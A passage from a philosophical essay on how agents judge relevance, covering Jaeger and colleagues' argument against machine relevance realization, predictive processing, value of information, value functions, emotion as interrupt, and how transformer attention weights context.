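Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make a much bolder claim. They argue that all organisms realize relevance, that the process is not computational, and that no machine can carry it out. Vervaeke is one of the authors. The argument goes roughly as follows:

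1. **Small and large worlds.** In a small world, such as a game of chess, every problem is already well defined. Organisms live in a large world, where cues are scarce and ambiguous and few problems are well defined. Algorithms exist only in small worlds, because a programmer has to supply the terms in which they work.
2. **Framing.** Before an agent can solve a problem by rule, it must turn part of the large world into a small one. It can't do this by rule as well, because setting the limits of each search would take another search, a regress like the one Dreyfus described. Nor can anyone list in advance all the features that might matter.
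3. **Self-manufacture.** Organisms can frame problems because they have goals of their own. A cell makes enzymes, which drive the reactions that make more enzymes, so its most basic goal is to keep producing itself.
4. **Precariousness.** An organism has a motive to pursue its goals because it will die if it fails.
5. **Conclusion.** Algorithms don't make themselves and have nothing to lose, so their goals come from outside. They don't solve the problem of relevance because "they never even encounter it".

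The step about small worlds confuses the terms a program works in with the things it can deal with. A digital camera records only numbers in a fixed grid, but its makers didn't have to list what people would photograph. Similarly, a neural network's programmer fixes its arithmetic but not everything it will learn to distinguish. Jaeger and colleagues reply that machine learning still happens within a frame that somebody supplied, if only implicitly. But a frog's eyes and nerve cells also limit what it can detect, and the frog didn't choose them. Language models are a further difficulty for this step because they cope with many situations that nobody wrote down for them.

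The framing argument works against an agent that has to use another search to set up every search. It doesn't show that organisms escape this regress in a way that machines can't. According to Jaeger and colleagues, a bacterium escapes it because it never has to work out that sugar is good. It inherits a way of swimming that evolved through trial and error over countless generations. A history in which some habits survived and others didn't therefore ends the regress. Learning algorithms also keep what works and drop what doesn't, so a machine can have such a history too.

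Jaeger and colleagues would answer that evolution has no predefined space of possibilities, whereas a learning algorithm searches a space that its designers fixed. This may let evolution produce more novelty in the long run. But they also count a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient today as relevance realization, even though it produces nothing new.

They call their conclusion an incompleteness claim, by analogy with Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They accept that an algorithm can partly mimic relevance realization, but say that it can never capture the whole. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because an incomplete method can still work well. Calculators add correctly despite Gödel's theorem, and an incomplete method could still judge relevance as well as people do, since people miss things too. It also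 matters little that the machine would only be mimicking judgment, because simulated judgment, unlike a simulated storm, can have real effects. If it makes a robot take the bomb off the wagon first, the battery is safe.

Some researchers are already building on such partial copies. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates the theory of relevance realization into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. It borrows Jaeger and colleagues' idea that relevance emerges through continued interaction with the environment. This shows that someone can find the theory useful for programming without accepting that relevance realization is beyond computation. It doesn't refute Jaeger and colleagues, because they allow for mimicry.

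The step about self-manufacture draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He described living systems as "closed to efficient causation", meaning that whatever makes the system's parts is itself made inside the system. Rosen argued that no algorithm could completely capture such a system. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) disagree in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*. A version of the paper titled *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus* expresses the closure in a standard notation for computable functions and concludes that nothing in principle prevents simulating it.

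Even if Rosen was right about cells, it wouldn't follow that judging relevance is uncomputable. A mathematician who spots a gap in a proof is judging relevance, but how her cells make enzymes has no obvious bearing on which line she should look at. Jaeger and colleagues argue that self-manufacture gives an organism a goal, and that the goal makes some things relevant to it. This excludes machines only if goals from other sources can't make things relevant. Sheepdogs suggest that such goals can. A sheepdog wants to round up sheep because farmers bred it to for their own benefit, and it still notices when a lamb strays. The dog is alive and cares about other things too, but it doesn't seem to judge relevance any worse when it pursues the goal that breeders gave it.

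Precariousness is a plausible explanation of why animals evolved to care about anything. But once a motive exists, it need not serve survival. For example, people go on hunger strike, and parents run into burning houses. Precariousness also isn't enough to make things matter, because a candle flame can go out and nothing matters to it. Jaeger and colleagues would say that a flame doesn't manufacture itself. That is true, but then precariousness adds little to the argument about self-manufacture.

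### Prediction, precision and feeling better

Some of the same people also connect relevance with a theory that is usually computational. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its predictions or to guide action. Some errors are only noise, so the brain weights each one by its "precision", an estimate of how reliable the signal is. In the simplest case, an agent expects a value *m*, observes a value *s*, and gives them precisions *p<sub>m</sub>* and *p<sub>s</sub>*:

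new estimate = *m* + [*p<sub>s</sub>* / (*p<sub>s</sub>* + *p<sub>m</sub>*)] × (*s* − *m*)

Suppose a driver expects the car ahead to be 40 metres away, but a glimpse suggests 60. The expectation has a precision of 1. In daylight the glimpse has a precision of 4, so the new estimate is 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 56 metres. In fog its precision is only 0.25, so the same glimpse moves the estimate only to 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 metres.

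In 2022, Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke proposed that relevance realization uses precision weighting to select what is relevant. According to Reynolds, they treat high precision as relevance and low precision as irrelevance, and they hold that trade-offs between exploring and exploiting, focusing and diversifying, and specialising and generalising constrain what an organism can find relevant. They also think affect helps adjust the weights to the context.

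Other work on predictive processing suggests what affect might be. Joffily and Coricelli (2013) identify valence with the rate at which prediction improves. More exactly, they define it as −d*F*/d*t*, where *F* is free energy, which roughly measures how badly the agent's model fits its input. An agent is in a good state when *F* is falling and in a bad one when it is rising. If *F* drops from 10 to 6, valence is positive, and if it rises from 2 to 3, valence is negative, even though 3 is a better fit than 6. This could explain why a beginner who is improving quickly sometimes enjoys a game more than an expert does. Hesp and colleagues (2021) instead tie valence to changes in an agent's confidence in its own plans.

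On either account, affect would help the agent decide when to shift its attention. If things keep improving, the agent should keep attending to what it attends to now, and if they suddenly get worse, it should look elsewhere. The shopper in an earthquake would get a strong signal that her shopping routine no longer fits. That would help with the between-context problem, though the signal wouldn't identify the new context.

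These accounts don't obviously require a body, since the formula for valence applies to anything with a predictive model. They also don't easily explain pain. An injection still hurts a man who predicted exactly how much it would hurt, even though he made no prediction error. A defender can answer that the body has fixed, built-in expectations, such as undamaged skin and a temperature near 37 degrees, so an injury counts as an error however well the man foresees it. This answer makes bodily needs part of the theory, but only as fixed expectations, which an engineer can also give a machine.

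Reynolds objects that equating relevance with precision begs the question. A driverless car can learn to trust its camera less in poor light, but this doesn't determine what it should attend to when a kangaroo does something unexpected. He worries that precision weighting becomes "a magic modulator" that theorists use to explain whatever needs explaining. Jaeger and colleagues similarly object that the theory assumes a set of channels for the brain to monitor and doesn't explain how the brain came to have them.

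Both objections apply to the driver in the fog. The driver can calculate how much to trust the glimpse once the distance to the car ahead is the thing to estimate, but the calculation doesn't determine why the driver should estimate that distance and not the height of the hedges. Bodily expectations don't determine this either, because, as Reynolds observes, an organism can stay within healthy limits in many different ways.

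### Giving machines something to lose

Damasio and his fellow neuroscientist Kingston Man agree with the enactivists that an intelligent agent needs stakes of its own, but think engineers could provide them. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they note that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask "whose goals?" They argue that an agent in an unpredictable world should put self-preservation above its other goals.

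Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, the regulation that keeps the body within the narrow range of conditions it can survive. Man and Damasio propose machines that do something similar. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), they say that current robots don't represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it, and they want to build an "artificial equivalent of feeling". They favour soft robots because a soft body full of sensors can register degrees of pressure, stretching and minor injury, so the machine could learn which things in its surroundings are good or bad for it. Their proposal does not report on a machine they had built.

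Jaeger and colleagues would deny that such a robot has real needs, because it doesn't manufacture itself and its designers chose self-preservation as its goal. But a goal can come from outside and still guide attention, as the sheepdog example shows. If a robot monitors damage to itself, changes its plans to avoid it and learns what causes it, it has something that works like a need, whether or not it feels anything. Experiments with need-driven agents can test whether this makes them better at anything, but not whether they care in the full sense Haugeland had in mind.

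A more basic problem, for living bodies as much as for soft robots, is that an agent can have something to lose and still not know which facts bear on losing it. Dennett's robot R1 had about as much at stake as a robot can have, but it didn't infer that the bomb would come out with the wagon.

An enactivist can reply that R1 stored the danger as one more fact and wasn't afraid of it. Fear might well have helped by keeping R1's attention on the bomb while it planned. But it would have helped only because the bomb was both frightening and relevant. Seager's worker at the petrol tanker had a living body and his life at stake, and he still overlooked the vapour.

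Vervaeke and Ferraro discuss a puzzle that illustrates the point without involving danger. Thirty-two dominoes cover a chessboard exactly, each lying on two neighbouring squares. If someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? People usually try one arrangement after another and come to suspect that it's impossible, but can't say why. The solution is easy once they think about the colours. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

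Everyone who tries the puzzle can see the colours. A large prize would make them care much more about the answer, but it wouldn't direct their attention to the colours instead of the number of squares. Even a direct hint may not help. In another puzzle, people have to join nine dots with four connected straight lines, which is possible only if the lines extend beyond the square that the dots seem to form. Vervaeke and Ferraro report that people did very little better when the psychologists Weisberg and Alba told them to go outside the box. Vervaeke and Ferraro think that wisdom depends on how people care about facts as well as on which facts they know. If caring about a fact means seeing that it matters, these puzzles support their view. But in that case caring is the same thing as judging relevance, so it can't explain how people judge relevance.

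Needs do help an agent in other ways. Suppose a delivery robot has to keep its battery charged. It can ignore a hill on its route when the battery is full, but the hill may be the most important thing about the journey when the battery is nearly empty. If the battery runs low enough, the robot should stop the delivery and look for a charger. So a need can change how much a fact matters, and can be a reason to switch tasks. But the robot must already know that hills use up its battery, and it must think of this hill before it sets off.

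## The view that a value signal is enough

In the last example, a low battery made a hill matter to a delivery robot. On the view that a value signal is enough, the battery did this by changing which outcomes were better and worse. The robot needs some ranking of outcomes, because without one, nothing it learned could affect what it should do. But the ranking doesn't have to feel pleasant or unpleasant, or come from a living body.

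The main argument for this view is that a fact can be relevant to one agent and irrelevant to another with the same beliefs. The colour of a wall is irrelevant to a robot fetching a battery, but it matters to a robot sent to match the paint. The two robots differ only in how they rank outcomes, so relevance to action must depend on that ranking as well as on the facts.

### What a fact is worth

Decision theorists have a measure of how much it is worth to learn something. According to *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020), Howard was the first to quantify the economic gain from a piece of information. The value of information is the expected best payoff after learning a fact, minus the best expected payoff before learning it:

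value of learning *F* = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*f*) × max<sub>*a*</sub> E[payoff of *a* | *f*] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[payoff of *a*]

Here *f* ranges over the possible answers and *a* over the available actions. Suppose Dennett's robot can pull out the wagon or leave it. Pulling it out has a value of 100 if there is no bomb on it and −1,000 if there is one. The chance of a bomb is 0.1, and leaving the wagon has a value of 0.

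1. **Before checking.** Pulling out the wagon has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. Leaving is better, so the best expected payoff is 0.
2. **After checking.** With probability 0.9 there is no bomb, and the robot pulls out the wagon for 100. With probability 0.1 there is one, and the robot leaves for 0. The expected best payoff is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.
3. **The difference.** Checking for the bomb is worth 90 − 0 = 90.

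If the robot instead learns that the wall is green, the expected payoff is still −10 for pulling out the wagon and 0 for leaving. It would leave whatever the colour, so learning the colour is worth 0.

The value of checking also depends on how likely the bomb is:

| Chance of a bomb | Best expected payoff before checking | Expected best payoff after checking | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
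| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 89 | 99 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking is most valuable when the robot is almost undecided between pulling and leaving. When the robot is certain there is a bomb, the threat is greatest, but it gains nothing by looking. So the value of finding something out doesn't simply rise with how frightening it is, although a known bomb is still highly relevant to what the robot should do.

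The value of a fact also differs from the amount of information in it. If the wall could be any of 1,024 equally likely shades, learning the shade provides 10 bits but is worth 0. Learning whether there is a bomb provides less than half a bit and is worth 90. Counting only information about which action is best doesn't fully solve the problem, because the best action may be hardly better than the next. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that an agent that always seeks the most information can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the value it could have had. The two measures coincide when the agent's task is to assign probabilities and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

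### One scale for unlike things

The calculation works only if the robot can compare a recovered battery with an explosion on a single scale. Animals have a similar problem when they must choose between resting, tending a wound and investigating a noise. Many neuroscientists think the brain solves it with a "common currency", a shared scale on which it represents the value of very different options. Some theorists add that this currency is pleasantness, or valence, but Williams points out that it need not be. Researchers also use representations of value to explain how people allocate attention and learn habits, and some of these representations seem to have nothing to do with pleasure.

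Williams also takes from Sripada the distinction between an agent that acts *as if* it maximised value and one whose choices depend on an internal value signal. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, an observer can assign numbers to its options and describe it as maximising them, even if no such numbers exist inside the agent or cause its choices. The value-signal view claims that an internal quantity helps cause the agent's choices, so consistent behaviour alone can't establish it.

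An agent may also do without an internal value signal once it has been trained. In reinforcement learning, rewards can adjust a program's habits directly, so the trained program may leave when it detects a bomb ticking on a wagon without representing how outcomes were ranked in training. Such a program could cope well with familiar dangers. But if it is told that today's bombs are all duds, it has to be trained again, whereas an agent that represents payoffs can change one number and immediately see no value in checking for bombs. The case for an internal value signal is therefore strongest where goals or dangers change faster than an agent's habits can be retrained.

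### Why the robot can't value every fact

The robot has to consider the wall to find out that its colour is worth 0. If it calculates the value of every fact before deciding what to look at, it does what R2D1 did when it listed implications to ignore. The value of information defines relevance well in such cases, but it doesn't give the robot a way to find what is relevant.

Even valuing every fact one at a time would miss facts that matter only in combination. Suppose a bomb is live only if its two switches point in different directions, and each switch is equally likely to point either way. Learning the position of one switch leaves the chance of a live bomb at one half, so it is worth 0. Learning both is worth 50 at the payoffs above. A robot with 1,000 facts to consider would also have to check 499,500 pairs, and then all the larger groups.

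R1 had nothing to look up, since it had already stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon. It needed to think about the consequence. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended the value of information to thinking, and *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition. The value of a computation is how much the decision is expected to improve if the agent does the computation and then continues to think as well as possible, minus the cost of the thinking. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

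Suppose R1 assigns a probability of 0.1 to moving the wagon having a disastrous side-effect, and working out what moves with the wagon would settle whether it does. If each inference carries a penalty of 2, that one is worth 90 − 2 = 88. Proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels is worth 0 − 2 = −2, so R1 shouldn't bother.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that an agent that chose its computations perfectly would not think forever. In their model, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. For R1, this limit on the average is 90 / 2 = 45. The agent may perform more than 45 in a particular case if the results keep cancelling out.

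This limit doesn't help R1 much, because choosing computations perfectly is generally as hard as solving the original problem, as Tuisov notes, so the regress comes back one level up. But *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) observes that some reasoning about what to think about can be better than doing none or trying to do it optimally. A common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. An agent that does this tends to stop too early, since changing a decision often takes more than one computation, as with the two switches. Even so, Hay and colleagues found that approximations based on the value of computation beat a widely used rule for choosing which moves to simulate in Go.

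They also give an example, adapted here to job offers and larger numbers, that shows why an agent can't just attach a permanent relevance score to each fact. A woman can keep her present job or take one of two others. The risky offer is equally likely to be worth −150 or 150 to her, and the safer one is equally likely to be worth 25 or 175.

- If her present job is worth 0, finding out about the risky offer is worth 25 and finding out about the safer one is worth 0. Even at its worst, the safer offer beats both her present job and the average for the risky one, so she would take it anyway.
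- If her present job is worth 100, finding out about the risky offer is still worth 25, but finding out about the safer one is worth 37.5. Now she would turn it down if it proved to be worth only 25.

Neither offer has changed, but what she should look into first depends on what she could fall back on. This is a problem for any theory that uses fixed tags, whether feelings or numbers, to pick out what is relevant.

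### Stored estimates of value

An agent can avoid most of these calculations by learning in advance how promising different situations are. In reinforcement learning it stores this in a value function, *V*, which estimates the future reward it can expect from each situation. To improve its estimates, the agent compares what it expected with what it finds one step later. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

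*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the old situation, *s*′ the new one, *r* any reward received on the way, and *γ* a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent then moves its old estimate a small fraction of the way towards the new estimate.

Suppose the robot enters a room it values at 60, hears ticking, and now expects a reward of 0. With *γ* = 1 and no reward yet, the error is 0 + 0 − 60 = −60. If the robot corrects a tenth of each error, it lowers its estimate for entering such a room from 60 to 54 before anything explodes. The large negative error could also signal the robot to stop and reconsider its plan.

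A simple example shows how a value function can leave out irrelevant facts. The robot estimates the payoff of pulling out a wagon by adding a baseline, a weight for ticking and a weight for red walls, all of which start at 0. On its first run it pulls out a ticking wagon in a red room and loses 1,000. It can't tell which feature caused the loss, so if it corrects a tenth of the error, all three numbers fall by 100. Over many runs, however, bombs are no more common in red rooms than in others, so the weight for red walls settles near 0, while the baseline settles near 100 and the weight for ticking near −1,100. The robot can then roughly estimate the payoff for any wagon by adding the baseline and the weights that apply. It doesn't have to work out whether the walls are relevant, because it has already learned that they make no difference.

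This takes much less computation than working through the consequences of every fact, although the robot still has to detect the ticking. Its estimates are also only as good as its experience, so it would give a silent bomb the same estimate as an empty wagon. Somatic markers and de Sousa's paradigm scenarios have the same limitation because they also depend on past experience. Neural networks can learn their own features instead of using a designer's list, which helps with situations that resemble earlier ones in less obvious ways. But R1 could not have used a stored estimate to recognize the danger of its first bomb unless it had already met something similar enough. Without that experience, R1 would have had to think, and its estimates could at most have indicated that the plan deserved a second look.

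### Sutskever on emotions and value functions

The comparison between emotions and value functions reached a wide audience in November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever described a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function, and asked what the counterpart of emotion in machine learning was. Sutskever answered that it should be "some kind of a value function thing", but said there was no great analogy because value functions didn't play a prominent role in AI work at the time.

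Sutskever explained the idea with chess. A player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and doesn't have to finish the game to learn from it. Similarly, a program that finds after a thousand steps that an approach to a proof is unpromising can learn not to start that way again, instead of waiting for a score on its final answer.

A little later he described the connection differently, suggesting that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way hardcoded by evolution. In this version, emotion influences the value function but is distinct from it. He also said that a value function isn't strictly necessary, because one can get the same results without it, "just more slowly".

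Sutskever's remark was about making reinforcement learning more efficient, and it doesn't show that agents can do without any value signal. A program trained without a value function has no early estimates of reward, but it still gets a score at the end that ranks its attempts as better or worse. Slower learning also doesn't imply slower action, since a program that took years to train may still react instantly. But an agent that has to learn while the bomb is ticking may not learn in time without a value function.

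### Interrupts and by-products

An agent can use a value function to detect that its plan is going badly, but something must also make it drop the plan in time. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, described how a mind that attends to only a few things at once could do this. It can serve many goals by working on one until it has succeeded, done well enough, run out of time or run out of ideas, and then moving on to another. Simon thought this requires no "special mechanisms to represent affect or emotion".

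Taking turns fails when something can't wait. Simon therefore added an interrupt system with two parts. One keeps watching for urgent conditions while the main work goes on, and the other can set that work aside. It responds to:

- events outside, such as a loud and unexpected noise;
- needs of the body, such as thirst, which grows until it passes a threshold;
- memories that provoke anxiety.

In Ransom's supermarket, the earthquake would interrupt the shopping without the woman having to compare it with the missing milk.

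Simon called this interrupt mechanism emotion, so he did connect relevance with emotion. But he defined emotion by what it does and largely set aside the feelings that accompany it. He thought these feelings were probably the mind's perception of bodily arousal that the interruption had already caused. He cited evidence that animals still display normal emotional behaviour after losing most of the connections between the brain and the nerves that produce this arousal.

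Simon also predicted that people become less emotional as they gain skill. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist can talk and ride with few interruptions and little emotion. If he is right, emotion matters most in unfamiliar situations and isn't the usual way of finding what is relevant in familiar ones. This role fits the between-context problem better than the within-context one, which is the opposite of Ransom's conclusion. But the interrupt system has to run continuously, so its tests must use little computation, and simple tests like these respond best to things that are loud, sudden or already associated with danger. They would easily detect the earthquake but might miss a quiet remark that shows a friend has misunderstood the whole conversation.

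The philosopher Aaron Sloman distinguished more sharply between emotion and the mechanisms that produce it. *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck, 2002) quotes his view that "mechanisms required for intelligence sometimes produce emotions", which doesn't imply that intelligence requires emotions. An agent with limited time in a changing world needs fast alarms that can override slower thought. When these alarms conflict with its plans, the agent may end up in a state like panic or guilt, but that state is a by-product the agent doesn't need.

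Emotion and judgment might fail together because both depend on the same mechanism, so their failing together doesn't show that judgment depends on emotion. It also doesn't prove that emotion is a by-product of that mechanism, since the two would also fail together if judgment did depend on emotion.

Alvarado and colleagues argue that a mind with several layers needs something to coordinate them, and that designers who leave emotion out will have to specify a response to every conflict in advance. They add that calling the coordinating mechanism something else doesn't change its function, just as labelling a variable "anger" doesn't make it emotional. But if labels don't matter, an engineer who builds an alarm with adjustable priorities has supplied the coordination they want, and calling it emotion adds nothing to its function.

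### Emotion as the weighting of goals

The physicist Claudius Gros (2021), in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, gives emotion a larger role. An agent that can do many things must decide how to divide its time among them, and it can't calculate the best possible life because the forecasting would take too much computation. Gros argues that an agent can analyse its options logically but also needs a way to weight them, and that people use emotions for this. He thinks that more intelligent agents have more kinds of options and so need more kinds of emotion, which means an AI at or beyond the human level would need a wide range of them. These would have to match human emotions in function but not necessarily in how they feel.

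Gros illustrates this with a program that chooses whether to play Go, play chess or chat. After each activity, the program rates it for satisfaction, challenge and boredom. A game might count as challenging if the program's chance of winning fell very low at some point. The program also has a "character", a preferred mixture of these experiences, and it adjusts how often it does each activity until its experiences match that mixture.

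Suppose chess is satisfying 80% of the time and challenging 20% of the time, and Go is the reverse. A program whose character is set to 65% satisfaction and 35% challenge should play chess three quarters of the time, since 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65. A program that maximised satisfaction alone would play only chess. So Gros's agent differs from one that maximises a single kind of reward, and this might keep it from focusing too narrowly on one goal.

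Gros's example program still has a value signal in the sense used here. The gap between its experience and its character is an internal quantity, and the program does better as the gap shrinks. Nothing in the program has to be pleasant or unpleasant, and Gros doesn't claim that it corresponds to particular brain states. The program allocates time among activities but doesn't find the relevant facts within an activity. Gros says that fear directs thought to the danger at hand, but the program has no such mechanism.

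Gros has a separate argument for feelings. He suggests that people can control their emotions only because they notice them, as when someone feels a craving for food and resists it. A being with no feelings would just eat. This is a plausible reason for an agent to be able to monitor its own values. But a program can monitor a number without feeling anything, so the argument supports self-monitoring more than it supports felt emotion.

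Other theories identify affect with a computation of this sort. One is the proposal that valence *is* the rate at which prediction improves. Another, proposed by Eran Eldar and colleagues in 2016, is that mood reflects whether recent outcomes have been better or worse than expected. In a simple version, mood moves halfway towards each new prediction error. After errors of 10, 10 and −5, a mood that began at 0 goes to 5, then 7.5, then 1.25, so it is still positive after the disappointment. This could help an agent when good outcomes tend to occur close together, as do bad ones. If several trees have more fruit than expected, it may be spring, and the agent should expect more from trees it hasn't visited yet.

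If mood is only this computation, then a few lines of code have a mood. Some will conclude that we have learned something about mood, and others that the theory has left something out. The program runs the same calculation and finds the same trees whichever of them is right.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Williams describes a cool-headed chess player who tracks how well the game is going without much pleasure or displeasure. This value signal guides the player's attention, so the player notices a sudden threat to the queen at once. Someone who uses "emotion" for any state that weights options will say the player has emotions, while someone who thinks emotions must be pleasant or unpleasant will say the player is managing without them. They may agree about everything that happens in the player's head and disagree only about what "emotion" means.

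Alvarado and colleagues would question the example. Like Damasio, they think that much of emotion is outside awareness, so the player might have feelings too faint to report. But chess programs also detect threats to the queen, and few people would think they have faint feelings. Chess is a closed game, though, so it can't show that a bare score would be enough in an open world.

To get beyond words, one can ask what would have to be added to a value signal to make it functional valence, and whether an agent would then judge relevance any better. Williams lists several markers of valence. Sharing a common currency is a weak one, since plain value signals can do that. The others demand more:

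| Marker | A plain score | Functional valence |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards more or less of something | Ranks options when the agent compares them | Keeps the agent at what is going well and makes it break off what is going badly |
| Pull towards changing the state itself | The agent has no interest in the score as such | The agent acts to end or prolong the state, as people take painkillers |
| Being the agent's own | The agent may compute the same score for anyone | Being in the state differs from attributing it to someone else or acting it out |
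| Effects on other thinking | Affects only the choice at hand | Also shifts attention, memory, the reading of ambiguous signs and sensitivity to losses |

Motivation alone doesn't satisfy the list, because people can want things they don't enjoy. A direction inside a language model that tracks value doesn't satisfy it either, unless it has the listed effects.

Researchers can test some of these effects without asking the subject anything. In one kind of experiment, they train animals to approach one cue for a reward and avoid another that signals punishment, then present a cue halfway between the two. Animals in a bad state are often more likely to avoid it. A similar test on a robot could show whether damage to its gripper makes it more cautious about an ambiguous sound in another room.

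The effects on other thinking are the most likely to help with relevance. After one narrow escape, Dennett's robot should probably look harder for other dangers, and a score that affected only its choice of what to do with the wagon wouldn't make it do so. But looking harder is useful only when dangers tend to occur together. Otherwise, the robot would waste time on harmless noises. An engineer could also build in this useful effect directly, by letting recent errors raise the priority of checking for danger.

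The pull towards changing the state itself is harder to justify, because a robot that wanted to silence its alarm could cover its microphone instead of leaving the room. A defender of valence can answer that people find it hard to put an unpleasant state aside, so it keeps their attention on a problem until they deal with it, whereas an agent can register a low score and move on. That persistence would have helped R1, but the robot could get it from an alarm that repeats until the danger has passed, without wanting to silence it.

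## The view that relevance can be learned from prediction

On the view that relevance can be learned from prediction, an agent needs only to learn what tends to go with what, by guessing what comes next and adjusting itself when it guesses wrong. An agent that had learned this well would connect ticking with bombs and the colour of the walls with hardly anything. It wouldn't need a ranking of outcomes as good or bad. An alarm that keeps sounding until a bomb is gone does depend on such a ranking, because it works only if somebody, or some training process, has settled that explosions are bad. The main evidence for the view comes from large language models, which begin as pure predictors of text.

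Training to reduce prediction error favours accurate guesses over inaccurate ones, but it doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse for the agent. For example, someone who correctly predicts that an earthquake will destroy their house has made no prediction error, even though losing the house is bad for them.

The view has two forerunners. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people often judge well with simple heuristics that ignore most of the available information. For example, if only one of two German cities has a football team in the top division, one can guess that it is the larger city without considering anything else. Other researchers proposed that the mind is divided into specialised modules. A module for recognising faces receives only visual information, so irrelevant facts such as the price of tea never reach it. Heuristics and modules can work well on the tasks they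 suit. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a search program with simple rules about what to try first on the screen clearly beat the language models of the time at unfamiliar puzzle games. But a heuristic that suits one task may be useless for another, so something has to select the right one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did much to popularise modules, thought that the frame problem remained a deep difficulty for general reasoning.

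### How a transformer weights its context

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that read text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). They contain many components called attention heads, each of which draws information from earlier tokens to the current position. A head works as follows:

1. It computes a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, which represents roughly what kind of information would help there.
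2. It computes a key for each available token, which represents roughly what kind of information that token offers.
3. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives a score, which is high when the two match.
4. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax.
5. It adds up the information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights and passes on the result.

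If *q* is the query, *k<sub>i</sub>* the key of token *i*, and *d* the number of entries in each, the weight on token *i* is:

*a<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*q* · *k<sub>i</sub>* / √*d*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*q* · *k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d*)

Suppose a model is predicting the next word of "The bomb is on the wagon and the walls are green. When the robot pulled out the wagon, out came the". If we count only the tokens "bomb" and "green", and their scores after division by √*d* are 2 and 0, then "bomb" gets a weight of *e*² / (*e*² + *e*⁰) ≈ 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88, and "green" gets about 0.12.

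The weights can get very small but never reach 0, so irrelevant tokens always reduce the weight left for relevant ones. If the text contained a hundred other tokens that scored 0, "bomb" would get a weight of only 7.39 / 107.39, or about 0.07. It would need a score of about 6.6 to get back to a weight of 0.88.

A head scores every token available to it. This may sound like R2D1 going through its list of implications, but each score takes only a short sum, and the computer can do these sums at the same time. The model also doesn't go through the vast store of knowledge in its trained connections item by item. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes part of how it draws on that knowledge. When a model reads "Germany", layers that process each token separately add information associated with Germany to the model's representation of that token. Facts about Germany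 become available because the text mentioned Germany, while most other facts play no part. This is at least similar to Dennett's snack-maker, who relies on a great deal of knowledge without reviewing it.

### How prediction strengthens attention

At first the scores are more or less random. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single head chooses between "bomb" and "green", and that its weight on each word is also the probability it gives that word. Both scores start at 0, so each word has a probability of 0.5. The next word in the training text is "bomb". The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word, and training moves each score in the direction that reduces this error. With a step size of 1, the score for "bomb" rises by 0.5 and the score for "green" falls by 0.5, which raises the weight on "bomb" to 0.73. Two more steps on the same example raise it to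 0.82 and then 0.87.

More generally, the push on the score of token *i* is proportional to

*a<sub>i</sub>* × (*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h̄*)

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the token's information pushes the prediction toward the right word, and *h̄* is the weighted average of this over all the tokens. Tokens that help more than average gain attention, and the others lose it. Real training changes the numbers that produce the queries and keys, so what the model learns from this sentence carries over to others.

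One can therefore define the predictive relevance of a piece of information as the amount by which it improves the prediction of what comes next:

predictive relevance of *c* = log₂ P(what comes next | *c* and the rest) − log₂ P(what comes next | the rest)

If the sentence about the bomb raises the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.8, its predictive relevance is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. True information can make a particular prediction worse, but an ideal predictor would never do worse on average with more of it. A model that predicts worse on average when given irrelevant text is therefore not an ideal predictor.

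Kukreja and colleagues measured something close to predictive relevance. They put various sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and recorded how the model's raw score for "Berlin" changed, before the conversion into probabilities:

| Text added before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
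| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The sentence about France helps because it shows what kind of answer to give. The longer sentence about computers is irrelevant to the question, but it does nearly as much harm as a false answer.

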